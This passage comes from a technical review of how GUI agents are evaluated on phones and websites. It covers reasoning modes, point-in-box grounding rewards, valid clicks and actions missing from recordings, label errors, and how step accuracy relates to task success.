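| In training and testing | 42.7 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 25.2 |
| In training only | 42.5 | 52.0 | 88.2 | 18.3 |
| Never | 43.4 | 48.7 | 85.2 | 12.2 |

Of the 115 AndroidWorld tasks, the three versions completed 29, 21 and 14. The drop from 29 to 14 is unlikely to be accidental, but the drop from 29 to 21 could be partly chance. Without reasoning, step accuracy fell by 7.1 points on high-level phone instructions and 4.3 on low-level ones, and it rose slightly on websites. Some of the larger loss on whole tasks is expected, because one wrong step can spoil several later ones.

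Before GRPO, turning reasoning off in the action-aware SFT model raised its step accuracy on Multimodal-Mind2Web from 32.0% to 37.1% but reduced the number of AndroidWorld tasks it completed from 15 to 10. Multimodal-Mind2Web uses websites and AndroidWorld uses phones, so the difference in platform may explain part of this contrast. On AndroidControl, the same change lowered high-level accuracy by 1.8 points and left low-level accuracy almost unchanged.

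An agent in a running environment has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. It may need to notice that its last tap did nothing, or that it has opened the wrong app. Yang and colleagues also counted a task as complete only if the agent declared it finished, so the agent had to judge its own progress. Their training data contains such reasoning, with screen descriptions, reflection and planning. Recorded steps rarely test this reasoning, because the earlier actions in the recording were usually sensible.

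Written notes can help even without this training. Adding a module that summarises each step raised the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B's score on AndroidWorld from 27.0% to 36.5%.

Reasoning had mixed effects on the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested in early 2025. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on AndroidWorld tasks from 55.2% to 64.7%, but lowered its accuracy at drawing boxes around ScreenSpot targets from 27.5% to 11.4%. In their AndroidWorld test, the agent chose among numbered marks on the screen, so it could benefit from better decisions without having to write coordinates. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on both benchmarks with reasoning, although its reasoning version was a separate experimental model.

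Reasoning can also make an agent's choices more varied. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) found that reasoning lowered step accuracy when models had one attempt. It helped on steps where the models' answers without reasoning had varied between attempts, but hurt where those answers had been stable. With eight attempts per step, models that reasoned were more likely to match the recorded action at least once. This variety could be useful in GRPO, which learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ, and it may be why UI-R1-E-3B benefited from reasoning early in its training. Some of the additional actions may also have been valid but absent from the recording.

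### Choosing a mode from a grounding score

Reasoning on every step takes more tokens and time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ScreenSpot, it raised average output from 37.6 to 238.5 tokens. Some newer systems therefore reason only when a step seems hard. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes one, AdaGUI-R1, that cuts unnecessary reasoning tokens by 40%, and another whose slow mode takes 5.4 seconds instead of 2.6.

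A grounding benchmark can't show when reasoning is worth this drawback, because its instructions already say what to click. If a separate planner chooses the element, the grounder's score without reasoning is the relevant one. A single model that also plans should be tested in the mode it will use on real tasks. Grounding accuracy alone is also an incomplete guide to choosing training data. When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 grounding examples to the GRPO stage of their 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.3% to 61.4%, but step accuracy on Multimodal-Mind2Web fell from 49.1% to 43.9%.

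After action-aware SFT, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.0% on the ScreenSpot-v2 grounding benchmark without reasoning and 76.2% with it, but it completed a third fewer AndroidWorld tasks without reasoning. A developer who relied on the grounding score would therefore turn reasoning off and make the model worse at completing those tasks.

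## Correct clicks and actions that the rule marks as wrong

The point-in-box rule for scoring grounding accepts only one region of the screen for each instruction, but many interfaces offer several correct ones. In a list of code changes, for example, the identifier and the description of a change may both link to the same page, while the test data stores a box around only one of them. A click on the other link works but scores 0. Similarly, an agent may be able to reach a page through a menu or by searching, but if the recording contains only one of these routes, the rule marks actions on the other as wrong. This lowers test scores and, because training uses the same rule, can also penalise a model for correct actions during training.

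### Judging a click by its result

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often this happens with single clicks. They count a click as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the annotated target. Let $o(s, p)$ be the outcome of clicking point $p$ when the interface is in state $s$, and let $o_b$ be the most common outcome of clicks inside the target box $b$, ignoring clicks that do nothing. The correct clicks are then

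$$E(s, b) = \{\,p : o(s, p) = o_b\,\}$$

The point-in-box rule uses $b$ instead of $E(s, b)$, so it rejects correct clicks outside the box and accepts clicks on any part of the box that does nothing.

Yuan and colleagues mapped the correct clicks with a probe, a program that clicks on a web page in a real browser and records what happens. At each point it hovers, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It then labels the click with the first outcome that applies from a fixed list: loading another page, opening a new window, sending data to the server, opening a dialog, changing the visible page, or no effect. The probe blocks page loads and data submissions before they take effect and reloads the page after any click that did something, so every click starts from the same state.

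The probe made about 1,000 clicks on each of 94 pages of Gitea, a website for hosting code, and about 700 per page on Django Oscar, an online shop. A working target was counted as not matching its box if another element had the same outcome, if clicks just outside the box still worked, or if at least 10% of the box did nothing. This was true of 17.7% of 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar. The most common cause was equivalent elements, which affected 15.1% of targets on Gitea and 27.5% on Oscar. Most were duplicate links, such as a product's picture and its title. The next most common on Gitea were labels that activate the checkbox or text field beside them.

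Yuan and colleagues then used the probe to carry out the clicks of three grounding models. The table shows, in percent, accuracy under each rule and the share of clicks outside the box that still had the right outcome.

| Model | Gitea, box | Gitea, outcome | Gitea, rejected but correct | Oscar, box | Oscar, outcome | Oscar, rejected but correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 20.5 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 34.0 |
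| GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 19.9 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 17.6 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 29.7 |

About one in five rejected clicks on Gitea was correct, and about one in three on Oscar. The gain of about two points per model may be too low. On Gitea, the rescued clicks make up about 3.6% of all items, but just under 2% of the clicks inside the box had a different outcome from the mapped one, which offsets part of the gain. Clicks on the exact centre of every box failed at about the same rate, so most of this loss probably comes from pages that behaved differently between runs rather than from bad clicks.

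The gain on Gitea comes mainly from ambiguous instructions. Each instruction used a template, such as "Click the link" followed by the link's text, and 193 of them matched several elements that had the same outcome. On these items, the models scored 28.5% to 35.2% under the box rule and 90.7% to 100% by outcome. They often chose a matching element other than the one annotated.

To test whether the template caused this, Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite every instruction as a request a user might make, such as "Go to the admin configuration page". The new instructions were harder, and box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, but 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar still worked. About a tenth of the rewrites they checked were unsuitable, but the effect clearly doesn't depend on the template. It may depend on the applications, since code sites and shops have many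 duplicate links.

### One-point gains on ScreenSpot-v2

ScreenSpot-v2 contains only screenshots, so no program can test what its clicks would do. Yuan and colleagues collected the misses of 11 models, merged near-identical clicks and judged 360 of the resulting cases without seeing the models' names. They judged 22 clicks to be correct: 13 were on another element with the same function, and nine were on the target but outside its box, for example where the box covers only the icon of a larger button. These 22 make up 6.4% of the cases, excluding 17 that they couldn't decide from the screenshot. Two independent reviewers agreed closely with these judgments on a sample of 60 cases.

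The share was 14.4% on web screenshots but only about 1% on phone and desktop ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that web pages routinely have several elements that perform the same action, while a button in a phone or desktop program usually has a single clickable area.

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model as the judge and reached a lower estimate. They sampled 500 cases in which a grounding model had clicked the wrong element according to the annotation, and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash which element fitted the instruction. In 94% of cases it chose only the annotated one. The other 6% include wrong labels and unclear instructions, so valid alternatives account for less than 6%. The two results are compatible because this sample came from five datasets, including ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers professional desktop software. Most clicks outside the box are therefore real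 errors, except on certain kinds of web page.

A larger share of strong models' misses are correct clicks that the rule marked as wrong. In the ScreenSpot-v2 audit, 20.6% of the misses by the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were correct clicks, compared with 2.9% of the misses made only by 3-billion-parameter models. We would expect this if strong models make fewer real errors while the rule's own errors remain. Counting these clicks as correct raises a model's estimated accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B gains the most, rising from 93.4% to 95.2%, but this estimate is based on only eight correct clicks among 30 misses, and its 95% interval is 94.1% to 96.3%.

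Corrections of this size matter because researchers often report gains of about a point. Yuan and colleagues collected 58 comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size. The table sets the median gap beside the sources of error they measured on ScreenSpot-v2. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run.)

| Quantity | Size in points |
| --- | --- |
| Median gap between new and earlier models | 1.15 |
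| Correction for valid clicks outside the box | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Spread over three seeds, box reward | up to 1.3 |
| Spread over three seeds, reward that credits equivalent clicks | up to 2.6 |
| 95% margin on the difference between two strong models | ±1.3 to ±1.5 |

More training runs average out differences between seeds, and more test items reduce sampling error, but neither removes the rule's bias toward undercounting valid clicks. When two models are compared, only the difference between their corrections matters. The correction shrinks UI-Venus's lead over GTA1 from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Three pairs of models, all with gaps under a point, swapped places after correction, but the corrected differences were too small to settle their order.

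None of the 29 papers in the survey reported how much its ScreenSpot-v2 results varied between runs. New models led in 38 of the 58 comparisons, but 21 of those leads were 1.42 points or less. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiments, an effect of 1.42 points reversed when they changed the seed.

### Does the box rule harm training?

A reward that credits all valid clicks might train a better model. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GTA1's implementation of GRPO. They split the Gitea items by page layout, so that the 1,841 test items came from layouts absent from the training items. They then dropped the training items that the base model always got right. Of the 1,589 that remained, 313 had at least one equivalent element. They trained one version with the point-in-box reward and another with a reward that also gave 1 for clicks inside the box of an equivalent element.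 They trained each version three times with different seeds, for 396 updates per run.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the three seeds, scored by outcome on Gitea and Oscar and by the box rule on the other two tests.

| Training | Gitea, new layouts | Oscar | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Point-in-box reward | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
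| Equivalent clicks also credited | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

The two rewards differ by less than a quarter of a point on every test. Single runs would have been misleading, because on ScreenSpot-v2 the reward that credits equivalent clicks scored 1.42 points higher with one seed and 1.42 points lower with another, and both differences were statistically significant by the usual test. A third version, with the changes that Yang and colleagues propose to reduce the effect of false negatives, ended within half a point of the box reward.

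Yuan and colleagues explain the tie by arguing that the box reward's mistakes are label noise that averages out. Suppose a page has two links with the same text and destination, and each is the target in one of two training items that share a screenshot and instruction. For each item, the model samples three clicks on the upper link, three on the lower link and two elsewhere. When the box surrounds the upper link, clicks on that link get an advantage of +1.29 and all others get −0.77. When it surrounds the lower link, the two links swap values. Over both items, a click on either link has a total advantage of +0.52 and a click elsewhere has −1.55, so the model still learns to avoid real errors and learns no preference between the links.

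The results fit this explanation. On 96 test items with several equivalent matches, every trained model reached the right outcome every time but chose the annotated copy only 27% to 29% of the time. The base model already got 92% of these items right, so getting all of them right would have added only about 0.4 points to the Gitea score.

However, the noise cancels only if the labels are spread over the equivalent elements. Yuan and colleagues' method tends to spread them because it turns every working element with visible text into an item, up to 40 per page. But people who record tasks may have consistent habits. If they almost always press the search button instead of picking a suggestion from the list below it, the reward will consistently discourage picking suggestions. That does no harm while the button works, but it could leave an agent stuck on a screen that has only the list.

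The experiment was also limited to a small model, short training and items from one website. Three seeds are enough to rule out a difference of more than about one point on Gitea and Mind2Web, but not on ScreenSpot-v2, where the runs varied more. The experiment tested only single clicks, and an agent has many more correct ways to act in longer tasks.

### Several good actions, one stored

More than one type of action may be correct at a given step of a recorded task. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight, where a user could tap the search button, type a destination into the search bar or choose a shortcut for exploring trips. If the dataset stores only one action per step, the rule accepts only one of these.

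Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability. Let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of actions that correctly advance the task from screen $s$, and let $\tilde a(s)$ be the one that the dataset stores. The reward $\tilde r(s, a)$ is 1 if $a = \tilde a(s)$ and 0 otherwise. It is partially verifiable if

$$\tilde r(s,a) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \mathcal{A}^*(s), \qquad \text{but} \qquad \tilde r(s,a) = 0 \;\not\Rightarrow\; a \notin \mathcal{A}^*(s)$$

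In words, a match proves that an action is right, but a mismatch doesn't prove that it is wrong.

Suppose the goal is to turn on dark mode, and the agent can either open the display menu or tap the search bar in the phone's settings. The recorded action is opening the menu. If two of eight samples open the menu and six tap the search bar, opening the menu gets an advantage of +1.73 and tapping the search bar gets −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the six taps were real mistakes, but all eight actions are good. The update makes searching less likely, even though it may be the better choice on a phone with an unfamiliar menu. If all eight samples tap the search bar, the model learns nothing from the step.

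Im and colleagues tried to count how many actions are valid at each step. They took 508 phone tasks from existing datasets, had two language models propose actions for each of 4,173 screens, and asked human annotators to add, remove and vote on actions. The average step had 2.95 valid actions, from which they conclude that a dataset storing one action per step has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That figure assumes that agents pick among the valid actions at random, but agents and annotators will often both choose the most obvious one.

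Their own results suggest a much lower rate. Human judges who watched an agent based on GPT-4.1 do AndroidWorld tasks in the running apps put its task success rate at 32.3%. On recorded screens, the agent scored 16.2% when only the stored action counted at each step and 34.0% when any valid action did. For tasks of 5 to 11 steps, those two scores were 20.8% and 41.7%. When every step must match, the score over eight steps is halved if valid actions differ from the stored ones only about 8% of the time, since 0.92⁸ is about 0.51.

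The recorded route may not be the best one. In an example from *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, the shortest way to reach customer service takes four steps through the help centre. People often miss it and may take seven steps through the settings instead. If the recording follows the longer route, the rule penalises an agent that takes the shorter one.

Some newer tests store alternative correct actions. *SecAgent* (2026) describes a recheck of all 2,574 steps in its benchmark of Chinese apps. Many steps had several valid actions, such as tapping a tag or swiping sideways to reach the same page. For *ElderBench*, a test based on requests from older adults, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded several successful routes per task and merged them into a graph. An agent can follow any recorded route, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that having to match a recorded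 action at every step may still lower scores. Annotators can list common alternatives, but they can't be sure they have listed them all.

### When the stored action is wrong

Yang and colleagues' definition depends on the stored action being valid, but they found errors in roughly 20% of AndroidControl's data. On those steps the stored action is invalid, so the rule can reward a bad action for matching it.

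*AndroidControl-Curated* puts the share of flawed steps higher, at about 30%, but that figure includes unclear tasks and steps with several valid actions. In one example of a wrong label, the goal is to find literature-related art and the results are already on the screen, but the stored action is a swipe to the left. In another example, the goal is to look for a venison goulash recipe, and the stored action is typing the text, although tapping the search bar first is just as valid.

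The paper attributes 37.6% of "samples" to wrong labels, 24.1% to unclear tasks and 8.1% to multiple valid actions. These add up to about 70%, so they can't be shares of the whole benchmark if only 30% of it is flawed. If they are shares of the suspect steps, wrong labels are more than four times as common as uncredited alternatives. But the search for flaws covered only steps that three strong agents all failed. If one agent happened to choose the stored action, the step wasn't reviewed, so valid alternatives are probably undercounted. The search also missed any wrong label that an agent matched.

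Correcting the labels raised the step accuracy of five models by 3.1 to 6.2 points on high-level instructions. An earlier scoring change, which accepted any click inside the target's box instead of requiring a close match to the recorded point, had added 6.9 to 11.5 points.

In GRPO, a wrong label does the most harm when the model matches it occasionally. If one sample in a group of eight matches it, that bad action gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size.

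To remove bad labels, Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B ten times on each step and discarded steps where fewer than 30% of the model's actions matched the recorded action. This filter and a second check on click positions cut the data from about 170,000 steps to 81,000. In supervised training of a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised step accuracy on AndroidControl's high-level instructions by 4.5 points. But the filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard step, or from a step where the model prefers another valid action, so it also removes some of the difficult decisions an agent most needs to learn.

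### Clicks that pass but don't work

The point-in-box rule can also accept a click that does nothing, because annotated boxes sometimes include inert pixels. On Gitea, 2.6% of working targets had a box that was at least 10% inert. This hardly affected the strong models Yuan and colleagues tested, since the models' accepted clicks failed no more often than clicks on the exact centre of the box.

The problem is more serious for controls where the exact position matters. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 tasks such as setting a slider to a given value or picking a colour. Each task has one box around the whole control, another around the part that changes its state, and a record of the exact state the instruction specifies. The best of eight models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gou and colleagues' grounder, reached the exact state in 32.8% of web tasks and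 22.8% on average across platforms. These models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones, so the scores are probably out of date. But all eight found the control much more often than the part that changes its state, and a test that accepts any click on the control would not detect this difference.

For a slider, the choice of box can make the reward useless. Suppose a volume slider runs from 0 to 100 and the instruction is to set it to 70. If the box covers the whole slider, a click that sets the volume to 10 gets the full reward. A Gaussian reward centred on that box would be worse, because it would teach the model to choose 50.

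A developer could instead store a box around the correct position, but each volume level takes up only two pixels. A model that typically misses by a few pixels would almost always get 0 under the binary rule. The Gaussian reward of Tang and colleagues wouldn't help much either. Its spread is half the width of the box, which is one pixel here, so a click five pixels away would score about 0.000004. A distance reward could teach this kind of control only if its spread were based on the model's typical error instead of the size of the target.

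## What theory says about steps and tasks

A model can match nearly every recorded step and still fail many tasks, because a task may need ten or twenty steps and one mistake can make it fail. The simplest way to relate step accuracy to task success is to multiply the probabilities of getting each step right. Yang and colleagues prove a more general result that also allows for valid actions missing from the recording and for differences between the recorded screens and those an agent reaches.

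### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task takes H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^H$$

| Step accuracy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 |
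| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who study how long language models can carry out simple instructions without a mistake. For a success rate s, the longest task is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising step accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts the error rate to a fifth and lets a model manage tasks about five times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that gains in step accuracy that look small can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. This is true only when accuracy is already high. Over ten steps, raising step accuracy from 94% to 99% increases task success from 54% to 90%, while raising it from 60% to 65% increases task success from 0.6% to 1.3%.

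This formula appears to underestimate how often current computer-use agents complete tasks. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model matched the stored action on 64.3% of AndroidControl's high-level steps, which would give a success rate of about 1% on ten-step tasks. The same model completed 42.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, but by the formula, a 42.6% success rate on ten-step tasks would require a step accuracy of about 92%.

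### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Average step accuracy doesn't show how errors are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its 20-step tasks and 90% of steps right on the rest. Its step accuracy is 95%, but it completes 56% of the tasks, compared with 36% if it had 95% step accuracy on every task. Mixing short and long tasks has a similar effect.

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that can be used to test the formula. On Auto-UI, a phone dataset with about eight steps per task, the agent matched 78.0% of steps, so the formula predicts that it would match the whole recording in 13% of tasks. It actually did so in 29.7%. Alternative routes can't explain the difference, because only the recorded path counted. The formula's prediction is much closer on the other dataset, Mobile3M, where tasks average just under five steps. The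 agent found the right element on 84.9% of steps, which predicts success on 46% of whole paths, and the actual figure was 43%.

The value of p also depends on how a paper averages it. Most papers average within each task first and then across tasks, according to Sager and colleagues. If an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and five steps right in a ten-step task, this method gives 75%, but counting all twelve steps equally gives 58%.

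Agents can also recover from mistakes. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the screens of ten phone apps and the actions that connect them. They had eleven models attempt 169 tasks on real phones, with at most 15 actions per attempt, and compared each run with the valid routes on the map. AI agents labelled the steps, and human experts checked a 10% sample. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% left the valid routes or looped at least once. Depending on the model and how detailed the instructions were, agents returned to a valid route after 56% to 86% of their deviations, taking 1.4 to 2.3 steps on average to do so.

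If an agent recovers from a share r of its mistakes, and we ignore the extra steps, success becomes

$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^H$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95 and recovers from a mistake with probability r = 0.7, its success rate over 20 steps is 74%, compared with 36% without recovery. But r depends on which mistakes the agent makes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks in this test but had the lowest recovery rate, perhaps because a strong model makes mistakes mainly on screens that are hard to recover from.

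Valid actions that differ from the stored one also count as errors in step accuracy, so the true p is higher than the measured p. All these effects tend to make task success higher than the formula predicts.

An agent's own mistakes can have the opposite effect. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* explains that offline tests miss this effect because even the history they give the model comes from the recording. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect in a text task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half its runs.

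The researchers then planted errors in the history. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, although accuracy had fallen somewhat by then even with an error-free history. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by the planted errors. Adding numbers is very different from using a phone, but the result suggests that offline step accuracy overstates how accurate an agent will be after it has made mistakes, at least if it acts without reasoning.

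An agent on a phone can also repeat the same mistake, for example by tapping a button over and over when it does nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 65% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful runs under detailed instructions and 27% under short ones.

### A bound that allows for other valid actions

Yang and colleagues' theorem does not require steps to be independent or equally hard. For tasks of up to H steps, it gives a minimum for the task success rate J:

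$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

M is the offline match rate, which is the step accuracy on recorded screens. η is the average probability, on the same screens, that the agent chooses a valid action other than the stored one. This makes 1 − M − η the probability of an invalid action. C measures how far the agent's screens differ from the recorded ones:

$$C = \max_{t}\ \sup_{s}\ \frac{d_{\pi,t}(s)}{d_{\mu}(s)}$$

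Here $d_{\pi,t}(s)$ is the probability that the agent is on screen $s$ at step $t$, and $d_{\mu}(s)$ is that screen's share of the recorded screens. If an agent has a 6% chance of being on an error page at step 4, and that page makes up 2% of the recorded screens, $C$ is at least $0.06/0.02 = 3$.

The proof has four steps.

1. Assume that a task can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. The probability of failure is then no more than the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the H steps. This holds even if errors cluster.
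2. The probability of an invalid action at step t is an average over the screens the agent reaches at that step. Each screen is at most C times as common there as in the recordings, so this average is at most C times the average over recorded screens.
3. Assume that the stored action is always valid. The average over recorded screens is then 1 − M − η.
4. Adding up the H steps gives a failure probability of at most H · C · (1 − M − η), and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

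The second step also requires every screen the agent can reach to appear in the recordings. Otherwise $d_{\mu}(s)$ is zero for at least one of those screens and C is not finite.

If C is 1, the bound is close to the result of simple multiplication. When 98% of actions are valid, multiplication gives a success rate of 82% over ten steps, and the theorem gives at least 80%. Under the theorem, an invalid action doesn't have to cause failure, so an agent that corrects its mistakes will do better than the minimum.

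### Worked cases

| H | C | M | η | Minimum success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | none (the formula gives −1) |

Tripling C lowers the formula's result as much as tripling the length of the task. In the last row, where a fifth of the actions are invalid, the formula gives a minimum success rate of −1. Every success rate is above that, so the agent might complete anywhere from none to all of its tasks.

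Real agents are usually in this last situation. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, has a step accuracy of 64.3%, and AndroidWorld has a limit of 20 steps. Even with C at 1, the minimum is above zero only if η exceeds 0.307. That would require at least 86% of the model's mismatches to be valid actions, which is hard to believe.

A value of 1 for C is also less realistic than it looks, because C compares the agent's screens at each step with recordings pooled from all steps. Suppose every task takes ten steps and starts on a home screen that never appears again. That screen makes up a tenth of the recordings, but the agent is always on it at step 1, so C is at least 10 even if the agent copies the recordings perfectly. If the definition pooled the agent's screens over all steps too, C would be 1 for this agent. The proof would still work, because it needs only the sum over the steps,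 and the worked cases would make more sense.

The assumption about failure may not hold either, because an agent that follows a long but valid route can run out of steps without taking an invalid action.

The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why step accuracy might fail to predict task success than for forecasting a success rate. An offline test measures M but not C or η, and either can change during training. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision. One agent chooses the stored action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% of the time and an invalid one 10% of the time. A second agent's rates are 40%, 10% and 50%. The second agent matches the stored action twice as often, but its success rate is 50%, compared with 90% for the first.

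### Why single clicks are easier to predict

A grounding test has only one step, so H is 1 and no earlier mistake can take the model to an unfamiliar screen. The instruction usually fits only one element, which keeps η close to zero. Yuan and colleagues found that counting valid clicks outside the box raised accuracy by only about two points, even on web pages with many duplicate links. If the test screens also resemble those the model will be used on, C is 1 and the success rate is M.

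Differences between screens can still matter, since a model tested on ordinary screenshots may later have to work in dense professional software. In Yang and colleagues' grounding experiments, scores on ScreenSpot-v2 and the harder ScreenSpot-Pro rose together during training, which suggests the problem is manageable.

Grounding errors compound when a model is part of an agent. Zheng, Gou and colleagues observed this on live websites in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024). Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to describe each action in words and then pick the matching element from a list. When a person identified the element instead, task success rose from 37.8% to 51.1%, and the gap was wider on longer tasks.

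### Why offline task scores are usually too low

Some papers use recorded screens to score whole tasks, and count a task as complete only if every action matches the recording. Sager and colleagues warn that this understates success, and cite Zheng and colleagues' agent, whose success rate they give as 12% offline and 36% online. The original results show an even larger gap. The 12% is the offline score when the test forgives one wrong action per task. Under the strict rule, SeeAct scored 3.3%, and its online score was 37.8%. (The survey's 36% may come from another version of the paper.)

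The table gives the percentage of 90 web tasks completed. In the online test, a person watched the agent and judged whether it had completed each task.

| Agent | Offline, no errors | Offline, one error forgiven | Online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, person identifies the element | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

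Multiplying step accuracy across the steps of a task predicts the strict offline scores quite well. On what appear to be the same tasks, SeeAct matched about 38% of steps, or 63% when a person identified the element. The tasks ranged from 1 to 18 actions, and 37 of them needed no more than four. For this mix of lengths, multiplication predicts offline scores of roughly 4% to 6% and 14% to 17%, respectively. It fails only for the online scores, where an agent can take another route or correct itself. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the other routes, but they also describe GPT-4V noticing a phone number in the wrong format and proposing a correction.

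Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap on Mobile3M, which stores the pages that many different actions lead to. Their agent followed the exact recorded path in 33.5% of tasks but reached the final page in 54.1%. Some of the runs that reached the page by a different path may not be successes, because an agent can reach the right page without doing everything the task required.

A strict offline score should be a lower bound on task success if the recording is correct and the software still behaves as it did when recorded, because an agent that repeats every recorded action will end up where the annotator did. More lenient scoring loses this guarantee. When one error was forgiven, FLAN-T5-XL's offline score was almost three times its online success rate, because the offline test moves on to the next recorded screen even after a mistake. In ElderBench, Zhan and colleagues accept taps up to 50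 pixels off and text that matches only approximately, so some wrong actions may pass.

Offline scores also understate some agents' success more than others'. FLAN-T5-XL matched more recorded steps than SeeAct in all three parts of the test set, but online it completed 8 of the 90 tasks and SeeAct completed 34. FLAN-T5-XL had been trained on recorded tasks from the same dataset, so it probably learned the annotators' habits, while SeeAct's GPT-4V had no such training.

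## What measurements show about step accuracy and task success

The comparison between FLAN-T5-XL and SeeAct involved only a few agents. Many more models now have published scores for both single steps and whole tasks, but these models differ in many ways at once, so experiments that change one part of an agent give better evidence than comparing those scores.

### Scores from different papers

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for agents with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives scores, in percent, for the four earlier models that have results on both AndroidWorld and the phone part of ScreenSpot-v2.

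| Model | ScreenSpot-v2, phone | AndroidWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.0 | 57.8 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 93.6 | 33.0 |

The model that clicked most accurately completed the second-fewest tasks. But the grounding scores span only 2.4 points (12 of the 501 test items), and each has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.4 points, so the test can't reliably rank these four models. All four can find a clearly described button on an ordinary phone screen, but that ability alone doesn't determine whether a model completes 30% or 58% of its tasks.

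The AndroidWorld scores also depend on who ran the test. Cai and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 30.0%, a figure from the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, but Yang and colleagues measured 16.5%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures are 47.6% and 30.4%. Yang and colleagues allowed 20 steps and used a single model without helpers. When they added a module that summarised each step, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose to 39.1%. The test set-up can therefore affect scores about as much as the choice of model.

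Step accuracy on one platform can also be a poor guide to task success on another. *UItron* (2025), which presents agents for phones and computers, reports that its 72-billion-parameter model matched 92.4% of AndroidControl's high-level steps, compared with 74.7% for UI-TARS-72B. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the UItron model completed 24.9% and UI-TARS-72B completed 22.7%.

### Thirteen models under one protocol

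Yang and colleagues removed much of this confusion by testing many models in the same way. Thirteen of their single-model agents have scores on both AndroidControl's high-level steps and AndroidWorld. The two scores have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line. With low-level instructions, the correlation is 0.71. For the ten models with scores on both recorded and live websites, the correlation between those scores is 0.88.

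High-level step accuracy is therefore informative when models differ a lot, but much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched 46.5% of the high-level steps and completed 7.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 49.0% and completed 29.6%, and Qwen3-VL-4B matched 49.3% and completed 27.0%. The test has only 398 recorded steps, so each step accuracy has a margin of error of about ±5 points. The thirteen models also aren't independent, because eight are four base models and the versions that Yang and colleagues trained from them.

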